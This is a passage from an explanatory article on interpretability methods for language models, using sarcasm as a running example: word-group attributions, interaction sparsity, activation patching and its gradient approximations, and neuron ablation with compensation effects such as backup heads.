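Another approach is to build a model whose output is a sum of contributions from groups of inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) supports this with theorems about the errors of per-feature models and theorems about groups.

Suppose an output is 1 if two words are both present and 0 otherwise. Deleting either word lowers it by 1, and so does deleting both. To predict all three deletions, the words' individual scores would each have to be 1 and also add up to 1, which is impossible. The smallest possible total error across the three deletions is 1. A single score of 1 for the group predicts all three correctly if it is subtracted whenever any word in the group is missing.

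You and colleagues prove lower bounds of this kind for products of any number of inputs. They also define an insertion error, which starts from an empty input and adds a set $S$:

$$\text{InsErr}(S) = \Big|\,f^*(x_S) - f^*(0) - \sum_{G_i\subseteq S}\alpha_i\,\Big|,$$

where $f^*$ is the true function and $\alpha_i$ is the contribution of group $G_i$. In a per-feature model, every group is a single input. For a sum of two overlapping products, such a model can't avoid insertion errors either. The theorems express the bounds as solutions to an optimisation problem. You and colleagues computed these for 2 to 20 inputs and found that the total error grew roughly exponentially. They present exponential growth beyond that range as a conjecture.

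The total error grows because it adds up errors over every possible deletion, and the number of deletions doubles with each added input. The fitted curve gives a total deletion error of about 185,000 for a product of 20 inputs. There are about a million deletions, so the average error is 0.18, compared with 0.25 for two inputs. The total insertion error at 20 inputs is about 200, or 0.0002 per insertion. Nearly all insertions leave both products at zero, so scores close to zero are nearly always right but fail on the complete input. The bounds show that per-word scores can't be exact even for very simple functions, but not that the typical error grows with length.

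By the positive theorem, groups can achieve zero insertion and deletion error on any polynomial, with at most one group for each distinct set of inputs that appears in it. For the toy function, the groups are "love", which contributes 1, and the pair, which contributes −2, the same scores as at the start. The proof assigns each term of the polynomial to its own group, so it shows that suitable groups exist but not how to find them. A function of $n$ words can also need up to $2^n$ groups.

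The Sum-of-Parts model learns which groups to use. An attention module selects several groups, each containing 20% of the input, and an existing network makes a prediction from each group alone. A second module weights the groups, giving many a weight of zero, and the output is the weighted sum of the predictions. The model was more accurate than other explainable models on images but showed no clear advantage on text, and it was less accurate than the original network on both. Its error rate on image classification was 26.7%, against 9.7% for the original network and 30.6% for the next best explainable model. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, its error rate was 36.6%, against 31.8% for the original BERT, and one of the simpler methods did equally well.

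The contributions of the groups add up exactly to the output, but this guarantee is narrower than the theorem. The modules that choose and weight the groups read the whole input, so deleting "love" can change the groups and their weights. The old contributions may then fail to predict the new output. The explanation also doesn't describe how the original network combines "love" and "ignored" when they are in the same group.

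### How sparse are the interactions?

SPEX depends on most coefficients being close to zero, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail otherwise. Decent evidence supports this assumption. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions nearly reproduced language models' outputs on all masked versions of the inputs. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also found that most interactions were close to zero. For reviews of 128 to 255 words, the SPEX surrogate used 114 coefficients on average, fewer than the number of words.

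The result is different for short reviews of 8 to 15 words, where the surrogate used 370 coefficients on average, 37% of all possible ones. This may be partly because a simple rule can have a complicated parity expansion. If a model gave "I love being ignored" a score of 1 when all four words were present and 0 otherwise, a single plain score for the four-word combination would describe the rule completely, but the parity expansion would need all sixteen coefficients, each of size 1/16. A search that relies on sparse parities is therefore poorly suited to a phrase whose irony depends on every word, although a text that short doesn't need such a search.

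### Reading a list of interactions

A surrogate with 200 coefficients may predict the model well but explain it poorly. A parity coefficient describes what happens when an even rather than an odd number of certain words is present, and people don't read sentences that way. Plain scores are easier to understand but more sensitive to noise. Kang et al. and Butler et al. both say that people find interactions slow or difficult to interpret and that better visualisation is needed.

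Even a single interaction score can be ambiguous. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) notes that a negative interaction may mean that two features substitute for each other or that one switches the other off. "Obviously" and "totally" could have a negative interaction because either is enough to signal sarcasm, while "love" and "being ignored" have one because the second reverses the first. The single-word scores help to distinguish these cases. Two interchangeable clues would score 1 each, with −1 for the pair, whereas the scores in the toy function are 1 and 0, with −2 for the pair. This comparison is much harder in a text with hundreds of overlapping interactions.

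Bin Yu, who co-wrote the SPEX and ProxySPEX papers, has since argued for stricter tests of interpretation methods. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) proposes five tiers of evidence and lists SPEX among the methods that have difficulty meeting some of them. One tier requires validation on at least dozens of varied tasks. The SPEX paper used three main datasets, and the ProxySPEX paper used four.

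### Half-empty texts and missing facts

The faithfulness figures were measured on texts that nobody would write. Random masking hides each word with probability one half, so nearly every version of a 100-word text lacks between 40 and 60 words. A surrogate can predict the model's output on these fragments well and still be wrong about the full text with one word removed, which is usually what a user cares about. Kang and colleagues also tested masking only the most influential words, and SPEX beat the per-word methods on long inputs. But masked text was still unfamiliar input for their Llama model. You and colleagues argue that modern transformers cope well with missing parts, though the evidence they cite comes from images.

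Scores for combinations also cover only the words in the input. If the input includes the preceding conversation, an interaction between the thread and the reply would be good evidence that the model had related them. This could work for the comment about Ted Cruz if the writer's earlier remarks were included, but not for the joke about Morgan Freeman and atheism, which depends on a film that the text doesn't mention. A large interaction between "Morgan Freeman" and "atheist" would be equally consistent with a model that had learned about the film and one that had only learned to predict sarcasm when a celebrity and a religious statement appear together.

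## What can activation patching locate when a computation is spread out?

Two models might respond identically to every word deletion for different reasons, as with the Morgan Freeman joke, so you have to look inside them to tell them apart. Activation patching is the standard way to do this. It also keeps the input whole, which avoids the half-empty texts that word deletion produces. The results are easiest to interpret when a few components perform most of the computation, which may not be true of sarcasm.

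### Two prompts and one swap

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the basic procedure. You choose two prompts that differ in one respect, run the model on the first and store its activations. Then you run it on the second prompt, but replace one activation with the stored one from the first run and let the later layers recompute. The change in the output is the effect of that activation. You repeat the second run for each component of interest.

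Suppose that the first prompt is "I love being ignored", the second is "I love being thanked", and the model has to label each remark. Researchers call the first prompt clean and the second corrupted, even when the second is a perfectly good sentence. A common metric is the logit difference (LD), here the logit for "sarcastic" minus the logit for "sincere". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, rescale it so that 0 means no change and 1 means that the patch fully restores the clean output:

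$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

If the logit difference is 3 for the clean prompt, −1 for the corrupted one and 1 after the swap, the effect is 2/4, or 0.5.

A patch can score 0.5 even if the component doesn't carry half of the relevant information. Nanda points out in *Attribution Patching* that when the two prompts have opposite logit differences, such as 3 and −3, setting all the logits to zero also scores 0.5, so a patch that just breaks the model can look like a partial success.

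Most patching research uses simpler tasks than sarcasm. In indirect object identification (IOI), a model is given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" and should continue with "Mary". Nanda's corrupted prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. Patching the residual stream of GPT-2 Small at one layer and one position at a time showed that the information about the repeated name stayed at the position of its second occurrence until about layers 7 and 8, then moved to the last token. Nanda stresses that this traces where the information goes, not what the model computes from it. The model might detect the repeat before or after moving the information.

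### Restoring and corrupting are different tests

Activation patching can work in either direction. Denoising copies a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the clean activation is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use a small logical example to show that these tests can give opposite results.

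Suppose two attention heads, A and B, determine an output that is 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run. The table shows how much each patch changes the output if both heads are needed, if either is enough, or if each adds 0.5.

| How the heads combine | Restore A | Restore B | Restore both | Corrupt A | Corrupt B | Corrupt both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed (AND) | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
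| Either suffices (OR) | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Each adds half | +½ | +½ | +1 | −½ | −½ | −1 |

In the AND case, restoring one head does nothing because the other is still corrupted, so only restoring heads one at a time would miss both. In the OR case, only corrupting heads one at a time would miss both.

A detector that needs one head to respond to praise and another to respond to a bad situation is an AND case. With the toy function $f$, restoring a necessary component can move the output in the wrong direction. Suppose one head responds to "love" and another to "being ignored", and the output is 0 when neither is active and −1 when both are. Restoring the "love" head alone moves the output from 0 to +1, away from the clean value of −1. A search for components that restore the clean behaviour would therefore classify this head as working against it, although the reversal can't happen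 without the head.

Running both tests and keeping the results separate is more useful than averaging them. Averaging the size of each head's effect when restored and when corrupted gives ½ in every row of the table. With only two heads, this average is the Shapley value, which doesn't distinguish AND from OR, just as it didn't distinguish $f$ from its additive twin.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) map whole circuits by searching twice for the connections that matter to a task, once by noising and once by denoising. They label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. On the IOI task in GPT-2 Small, removing two AND connections into the same component did about as much damage as removing one. Removing a single OR connection did little damage, and removing two ADDER connections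 did much more damage than removing one.

Part of this agreement follows from the labels, since noising misses a connection when corrupting it alone has little effect. A more informative finding is that AND connections typically came from components with different functions, while OR connections nearly always came from components with the same function. The labels also depend on the relative sizes of the two circuits. If the noising circuit is much larger, some ADDER connections will look like AND connections, so Chen and colleagues kept the circuits about equal in size.

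### When many heads each do a little

Testing two heads together is easy, but GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Testing combinations of heads soon takes as much computation as testing combinations of words, so researchers usually patch one component at a time and look for large effects.

That procedure can miss a computation that many heads share. Zhang and Nanda count a head as detected if its effect is at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the heads contribute equally and additively, and the rest contribute nothing. Each contributing head's effect is then $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ standard deviations above the average, which is less than 2 when $p$ exceeds one fifth. If 29 of the 144 heads shared a computation equally, this rule would detect none of them, even if every effect were measured correctly. Real contributions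 are rarely equal, but selecting outliers will still pick out whichever parts of a computation are concentrated. Nanda says that patching is much less informative when a circuit is diffuse.

Patching several components at once can reveal more than patching them one at a time. In experiments on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers together. This gave more pronounced peaks than restoring each layer separately and adding up the effects, as one would expect if neighbouring layers depend on each other.

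The height of the peak also depended on how they corrupted the prompt. When they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, such as "The Eiffel Tower", a clear peak appeared around layer 16. When they substituted another landmark, such as "The Colosseum", the peak was hardly visible. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise. They suspect that noise pushes the network outside its normal range of operation, and they recommend substituting words instead. So whether a computation looks localised or spread out can depend on how the prompt is corrupted as well as on the model.

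### Estimating the swaps from gradients

Each swap requires a separate run of the model, and large models have an enormous number of parts. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla for a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Nanda's attribution patching, which has a confusingly similar name, estimates the effects of all the swaps from two forward runs and one backward pass:

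$$\hat\Delta = (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}})\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial a},$$

where $a$ is the activation, $M$ is the metric, and the gradient comes from the corrupted run. (For noising, the two runs change places.) For every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, Nanda estimates that this is about 30,000 times faster than real patching.

The formula assumes that the rest of the network responds linearly to a patch. In Nanda's tests on GPT-2 Small, this approximation worked well for the outputs of attention heads but badly for the whole residual stream and the first MLP, where a patch changes a lot at once.

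Kramár and colleagues identify two ways the estimate can miss an important component. One is saturation. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, and the first token's raw score is 6 higher than the second's. The first token then gets a weight of 0.998, and its weight barely changes with small changes in the lead, by about 0.0025 per unit. If a patch changes the lead from 6 to −2, the estimated drop in the weight is 0.02. The actual drop is 0.88, about 45 times as large. The remedy is to recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the steps after that.

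The other problem is that an error in the estimate can make a component's direct and indirect effects appear to cancel. Suppose a component raises the output by 3.0 directly and lowers it by 2.8 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.2. If the estimate of the indirect effect is 7% too large, the two parts almost cancel and the component appears to do almost nothing. Kramár and colleagues reduce this risk by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the sizes of the resulting estimates.

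Integrated gradients is a more general remedy. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, average the gradient over several blends of the two prompts' embeddings, so the score no longer depends only on the gradient at one end, which may be flat. Five blends were enough. They tested the method on six tasks by keeping only the highest-scoring connections in GPT-2 Small, corrupting the rest and measuring how much of the behaviour survived. On subject–verb agreement, circuits found with plain attribution patching failed completely until they had 1,000 connections, while those found with integrated gradients did much better. But on IOI, circuits from both gradient methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while those chosen using real patching scores quickly passed 80%.

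In the two-head example, plain attribution patching is exact if AND and OR are written as $AB$ and $A + B - AB$, so it misses the same heads as real patching. It gives both AND heads a score of zero from the corrupted run and both OR heads a score of zero from the clean run. If both activations change in proportion to the blend, integrated gradients gives each head ½ in either case, so it finds all the heads but doesn't show whether they combine as AND or OR.

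You can also blend a single component's activation and leave the rest of the run alone, which approximates an ordinary patch more closely. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compares this version with its own correction, which uses the network's curvature as well as its slope. The paper traces most of the error to nonlinear steps later in the network, not to the patched component. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

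| Model and task | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients | Curvature correction, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 40.6 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | too costly | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | too costly | 48.7 |

Both corrections nearly eliminate the error on IOI but leave most of it on factual recall. This may be partly because the IOI pairs swapped one name for another, while the factual pairs inserted a random token, which is a more disruptive change. Errors of this size can change which heads appear to matter. In GPT-2, attribution patching underestimated one head known to detect repeated names by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th instead of 7th.

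The newest approach measures a few effects exactly and uses the errors in their estimates to correct the other estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that on a single prompt the errors for many components have the same sign, so a small sample is enough to estimate the correction. This reduced the error by up to 26% compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates. The errors for a given component also recur across prompts for the same task. Corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error in average effects on factual completion by 75% to 79%.

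Gradient estimates are good enough to be useful. On *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), attribution methods were among the best at finding circuits. But corrections to gradient estimates aim to reproduce the effect of patching one component, and even a perfect estimate would be zero for each head in the AND case under denoising.

### Sentiment and sarcasm in GPT-2

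Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, used patching to study how context changes sentiment, with sarcasm as one of the test cases. The model was the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's final-layer activations, classified sentences as positive or negative with 95% accuracy on held-out examples. Hatua then swapped activations between paired sentences, one layer at a time, and measured how much the probe's output changed.

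The first experiments changed single sentiment words. Layers 0 to 3 were the most sensitive to these changes, mainly at the position of the changed word. The effects in those layers also varied little across contexts, with an average variability of 0.038, compared with 0.356 in the later layers. Hatua concludes that the early layers detect word sentiment largely independently of context.

The main experiment used 8,000 sentence pairs for phenomena such as negation, double negation, sarcasm and genre ("haunting" is praise for a horror film but probably not for a romantic comedy). Layers 8 to 11 held 46% of the total effect, layers 4 to 7 held 39%, and layers 0 to 3 held 15%, although Hatua had expected the effects to peak in the middle layers. For sarcasm and seven other phenomena, the effect was largest at layer 11, the last one. Hatua infers that GPT-2 handles most kinds of context, including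 sarcasm, through one shared mechanism in its late layers.

The paper also rejects a hypothesis it calls "distributed processing", but it defines the term in two opposite ways. In the methods section, the hypothesis is that effects concentrate in specific layers, and in the results section it is that they spread across layers. The same numbers would support the first version and contradict the second. They aren't very decisive, though, because an even spread would put 33% in each group of four layers, and the late layers exceed that only moderately. The middle layers exceed it too.

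Other results are hard to reconcile. The paper describes 14 phenomena in one place and 15 in another. It reports that seven of them peaked in layers 0 to 2, but also that layers 9, 10 and 11 were the top three for 13. These can't both be true of the same measure. The overall rise towards the late layers is probably the safest finding, but it is weak evidence about where GPT-2 processes sarcasm.

### From "amazing" to "decent"

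The sarcasm pairs changed the strength of a word inside a sarcastic remark, as in "Perfect, amazing weather" and "Perfect, decent weather", so both sentences were sarcastic. A component that detected the sarcasm would have nearly the same activation in both runs, and swapping it would change almost nothing. The patches can trace only the difference between "amazing" and "decent". Several of the other phenomena also involved changes in word strength, so it isn't surprising that sarcasm had a similar profile.

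GPT-2 may not have detected the sarcasm at all. The 95% is the probe's overall accuracy, and the paper gives no separate figure for sarcastic sentences. If GPT-2 represented "Perfect, amazing weather" as sincere praise, changing "amazing" to "decent" would still change the probe's output, because the sentence would become less positive. If GPT-2 represented it as sarcasm, the same edit should make the sentence less negative, as in Hatua's labels. The direction of the change in the probe's output could distinguish these cases, but the layer results give only its size.

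The late peak may also have a simpler explanation. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a component patched in a late layer has already received the clean version of everything before it. Its activation can therefore include what earlier layers computed.

Imagine a model in which layer 1 does half of the work and layer 5 does the other half, while the later layers only pass the result along. Suppose that you patch the residual stream at the last token, and that the probe reads the same position. The effect is 0 at layer 0, 0.5 at layers 1 to 4, and 1 at every layer from 5 to 11. Adding these up by groups of layers gives nearly the same shares that Hatua found:

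| Layers | Hatua | Invented model |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 15% | 17% |
| 4–7 | 39% | 39% |
| 8–11 | 46% | 44% |

In the invented model, the late layers hold the largest share of the effect although they compute nothing. GPT-2 may not work the same way. The paper says only that activations were replaced "at each layer independently". If these were what each layer adds rather than the running total, the late layers did contribute more directly. Even then, a late attention head might only be copying a result from another position.

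If the patches replaced the running total, a simple check is to measure how much the effect grows from one layer to the next. In the invented model, it grows only at layers 1 and 5.

### Indirect requests in two models

An informal experiment posted to an online forum applied this check to another property that no single word carries. It compared indirect requests, such as "Can you pass the salt?", with real questions about ability, such as "Can you lift this rock?". In GPT-2 Small, patching had the most effect at layer 5, which suggested a fairly localised step. In BLOOM-560m, a multilingual model, the effect peaked around layer 9 for requests and around layer 20 for ability questions. The peaks were visible only in the layer-by-layer changes, as the cumulative curve had at first looked like a steady rise.

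The experiment doesn't establish that the distinction is localised in one model and spread out in the other. It used only a few sentence pairs, and the sentences differ in their objects (salt and rocks) and actions (passing and lifting) as well as their purpose, so some of the effect may come from the words themselves. The two peaks in BLOOM may also reflect the direction of patching. Turning a question into a request is a different test from turning a request into a question, and the AND and OR cases show that two such tests can disagree even when the model uses the same heads for both.

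### Building a better sarcasm pair

A good pair would keep the remark the same and change only whether it is sarcastic. One way is to change the situation:

- My flight was cancelled. Great service.
- My flight was upgraded. Great service.

Most readers will take the first remark as sarcastic and the second as sincere, although the two are worded identically. The changed words should also have the same number of tokens in both prompts, so that each activation in one run has a counterpart at the same position in the other. An even better pair would keep the whole comment congratulating Ted Cruz on his "talkathon" and change only the writer's earlier posts, which would mock Cruz in one prompt and praise him in the other.

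The flight pair still has a flaw. A component that merely registers bad news would also differ between the two runs. To separate bad news from sarcasm, you need another pair with the same two situations and a remark that readers take literally in both:

- My flight was cancelled. Slow service.
- My flight was upgraded. Slow service.

You then measure a component's effect in each pair, on the same unscaled metric, and subtract the second effect from the first. If the component responds only to the cancellation and adds a fixed amount to the output, its effect is the same in both pairs and the difference is zero. If its effect also depends on the praise, the difference is not zero. The same subtraction defines an interaction between two words.

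The metric should measure sarcasm, not just sentiment, for instance by using the logit difference between "sarcastic" and "sincere" as answers to a direct question. The model must also be able to do the task. Mueller and colleagues say a mechanistic analysis is meaningful only if the model generally performs well on both the original prompts and their counterparts. In their tests, GPT-2 Small was right 92% of the time on IOI but only 6% of the time on simple multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object. It would be sensible to check a model's answers on the flight sentences before patching anything.

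One pair isn't enough either. You would need many situations and remarks, with patches in both directions. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow differences between prompts while exploring and a much wider range when confirming a proposed circuit. To confirm the circuit, you corrupt everything outside it at once and check whether the behaviour persists. This is a much stronger test than patching components one at a time, especially when the computation is spread out. A circuit that leaves out redundant heads can still pass, because one of two interchangeable heads is enough to maintain the behaviour.

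### A contrast has two sides

Even a perfect activation patching experiment would explain only the difference between two prompts, not either prompt on its own. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of replacing "Angela Merkel" with "Joe Biden" in a sentence about who leads which country. Patching then finds the components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but misses those that detect a political leader or predict that the answer is a country, because they do the same thing in both runs.

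The same is true of "I love being ignored". If the second prompt is "I love being thanked", patching can find components that respond to the situation, but a head that registers only the word "love" has the same activation in both runs, so its effect is zero. If the second prompt is "I hate being ignored", the head for "love" may show a large effect, while one that registers only the situation may show little. Both comparisons are valid, but the second prompt plays the same role as the baseline in integrated gradients, and Mueller and colleagues say that this prompt largely defines the task.

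This makes patching better suited to specific questions than to dividing up a sentence's sarcasm. For example, swapping Morgan Freeman's name for that of an actor who has never played God gives two prompts to compare. If the model calls only the original reply sarcastic, patching can show at which positions and layers the difference between the actors affects the answer. That would be decent evidence that the model uses something specific to Freeman. To find out whether it is his role in the film, you would need further comparisons, such as one with another actor who has played God.

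## Why can switching off neurons linked to sarcasm fail to remove it?

In an ablation test, researchers find the neurons that respond to sarcasm, switch them off, and check whether the model still recognises it. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?*, and accuracy on sarcasm fell by only 4.17 percentage points. When they zeroed the neurons for humour, accuracy on humour rose by 10.67 points. An ablation can have little effect because the neurons carried only a small part of the signal (spread coding), or because other parts of the network made up for the loss (compensation).

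### One neuron in a thousand

Suppose that a layer represents sarcasm along a direction, meaning a weighted combination of its neurons, and that 1,000 neurons have equal weight in it. For the direction to have length 1, each weight $d_i$ must be $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.032. The strength of the signal is

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{1000} d_i a_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$. If the activations lie exactly along the direction, then $a_i = s\,d_i$, and each neuron supplies $s\,d_i^2 = s/1000$. Zeroing one neuron removes 0.1% of the signal, and zeroing ten removes 1%. If $s$ is 4 and the later layers treat anything above 2 as sarcastic, you have to zero 500 neurons before the label changes. In a distributed representation those neurons also help to represent other things, so by then you will have damaged much else.

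A search for neurons that respond mainly to sarcasm is also likely to miss a code like this, because each of the 1,000 neurons is active for many kinds of text.

Real codes can be much more concentrated, though. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether a statement is true or false. When they replaced the activations of one or two neurons with those from a matching statement with the opposite truth value, the margin in favour of the right verdict shrank by 53% to 57%. This swap adds the wrong signal as well as removing the right one, so neutralising the neurons would shrink the margin by perhaps half as much if the response is linear. That is still hundreds of times more than 0.1%. A one-word verdict on a simple fact may well be more concentrated than sarcasm, but we can't assume that every abstract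 property is spread thinly.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) discovered compensation by accident while mapping the attention heads that GPT-2 Small uses for the IOI task, in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Three "name mover" heads copy the correct name to the output. To check for duplicates, the team knocked out all three, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because eight other heads took over. Four of these backups had behaved much like name movers before the knockout. The other four had not, and one of them seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

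Wang and colleagues suspected that this behaviour came from dropout, a training technique that encourages redundancy by randomly switching off parts of a network. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ruled this out as a general explanation by finding the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. They ablated its layers one at a time on 1,209 factual prompts. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, and late MLP layers that normally lower the leading answer's score lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score. They warn against concluding that a component is unimportant because ablating it has a weak effect.

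Both studies used narrow tasks, but Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text in several families of models. They define self-repair as a head's direct contribution to the correct token's score minus the drop in that score when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in many later layers, but it was usually partial and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

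Possibly 30% of this repair came from normalisation, the step that rescales the whole vector before the output, and involved no backup. Suppose the correct token scores 15, of which one head contributes 0.25. Removing the head makes the vector shorter, so normalisation might enlarge what remains by 2%. The new score is 14.75 × 1.02 = 15.045, slightly higher than before, although the head was helping. But final normalisation scales all the answers' scores together, so it can't change which answer comes first and can't by itself explain a rise in accuracy.

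### Is anything being repaired?

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a fully dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component until you remove the part it backs up. Their method therefore measures the effect of ablating each head with the name movers present and with them removed, and looks for heads whose ablation has a larger effect once the name movers are gone. It ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model.

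Gong and colleagues also showed that the backups partly compensate for losing the name movers. Removing the name movers lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' contribution roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68. When they held the backups at their original outputs to prevent this, the margin fell by a further 0.57.

"Taking over" may be a misleading description. Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of the apparent repair is an opposing effect that existed before the neuron was switched off. Suppose a neuron adds 3.0 to the sarcasm score and a later component always subtracts 40% of whatever the neuron adds, leaving a net effect of 1.8. Setting the neuron to zero also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 1.8. Someone who expected a fall of 3.0 would infer that the network had repaired 1.2, but the later component followed the same rule throughout.

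To test this idea, they varied the neurons' signal in steps from its normal value to its opposite, and measured the contribution $E_r$ of each later unit $r$ to the verdict. Most units followed a straight line,

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for the opposite. A negative slope $\gamma_r$ marks a counterweight, which contributes more as the signal weakens. Of 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. The proportion may not generalise, because the sample contained only units with a clear link to words for truth or falsity. The straight line is the more important result, since a backup that switched on only after a failure would produce a bend.

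In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) compared how six sizes of the Pythia model compensate for removed heads on IOI. They removed enough heads to cause a direct loss of 0.5 logits in each model. The smallest, with 410 million parameters, recovered all of it, while the largest, with 12 billion, was still down by 0.38. The small model has heads that strongly suppress the name it is about to predict, and they suppress it less when the name's score drops. The large model has much less of this suppression to reduce. In a second test with somewhat more damage, the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters both recovered about a third of the loss. These results come from one templated task, but they suggest that GPT-2 Small may be a poor guide to larger models, such as Zheng and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model.

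Patrawala, Feng and colleagues report a further complication in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026). In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer has just added. This happens in ordinary runs, mostly in the first two-thirds of the network. When they removed a layer's output from the next layer's input, the next layer could switch from opposing that output to pushing in the same direction. They caution that this removal puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

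### Neurons for emotions and rhetoric

Zheng and colleagues looked for neurons specific to six emotions and four rhetorical devices: metaphor, hyperbole, humour and sarcasm. They counted how often each MLP neuron in all 32 layers was active on the tokens of each kind of text. They then calculated the entropy of these rates, which is meant to be low when a neuron responds mainly to one label, and kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. That is about 4,600 neurons if it means 1% of all the model's MLP neurons. Most of the selected neurons' activity was in the layers after the 25th.

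The entropy formula has a problem as printed. It is

$$H = -\sum_r P_r\log P_r,$$

where $P_r$ is the share of tokens with label $r$ on which the neuron is active. These shares don't have to add up to 1, as the probabilities in an entropy should. A neuron that is active on 7% of sarcastic tokens and 1% of the tokens for each of the other three devices gets 0.32. A neuron that is never active gets 0, and so does one that is always active, so both would count as more selective. The code may well rescale the shares or filter out such neurons, but the paper doesn't describe a step that does so.

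Zheng and colleagues then tested the neurons by setting them to zero or to the average activation of the other neurons in the layer, and compared both methods with their own, adaptive masking. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Label | Set to zero | Set to the average | Adaptive masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | +5.46 | +6.79 | −9.25 |
| Sadness | +4.32 | −1.13 | −8.63 |
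| Anger | +7.92 | +5.84 | −10.14 |
| Fear | +1.22 | +5.37 | −7.85 |
| Surprise | −2.85 | −3.59 | −11.42 |
| Disgust | +3.47 | +5.62 | −14.26 |
| Metaphor | +3.37 | +5.62 | −7.29 |
| Hyperbole | +4.49 | +2.25 | −13.48 |
| Humour | +10.67 | +7.23 | −4.28 |
| Sarcasm | −4.17 | −5.78 | −10.61 |

Zeroing the neurons raised accuracy for eight of the ten labels. Sarcasm was one of the two exceptions, but its accuracy fell by only about four points, which hardly amounts to removing it. The paper doesn't report accuracies before masking, so we can't tell how much of the model's ability was lost. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have “Emotion Neurons”?*, had already found similarly mixed results for emotions. Removing the neurons sharply lowered accuracy for some emotions and left it intact or improved it for others.

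Zheng and colleagues conjecture that complementary groups of neurons compensated. Compensation can easily explain a small loss, but a gain of more than ten points would require consistent overcorrection, and the larger Pythia models recovered only part of their losses. A simpler possibility is that the model applied the label "humorous" too often. Suppose a test has 100 humorous and 100 serious texts. The intact model recognises 90 of the humorous ones but also labels 45 serious ones humorous, for an accuracy of 72.5%. Zeroing the neurons makes it apply the label less often. It now recognises 82 humorous texts and wrongly flags 15 serious ones. Accuracy rises to 83.5%, even though the neurons did push towards "humorous" and the model now misses more humorous texts. Separate counts of hits and false alarms would show whether this happened.

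### A mask that tightens until accuracy falls

Adaptive masking lowered accuracy for every label. It ranks neurons by how much their average activation differs between target and other texts, relative to their overall average, and starts from the top 10%. Instead of zeroing these neurons, it reduces each activation $n$ to

$$n' = n\left(1-\alpha\,\frac{A}{A^{\max}}\right),$$

where $A$ is the neuron's activation, $A^{\max}$ its maximum and $\alpha$ the strength of the mask. If accuracy on a development set doesn't fall, the procedure adjusts the selection threshold and increases $\alpha$, then tries again.

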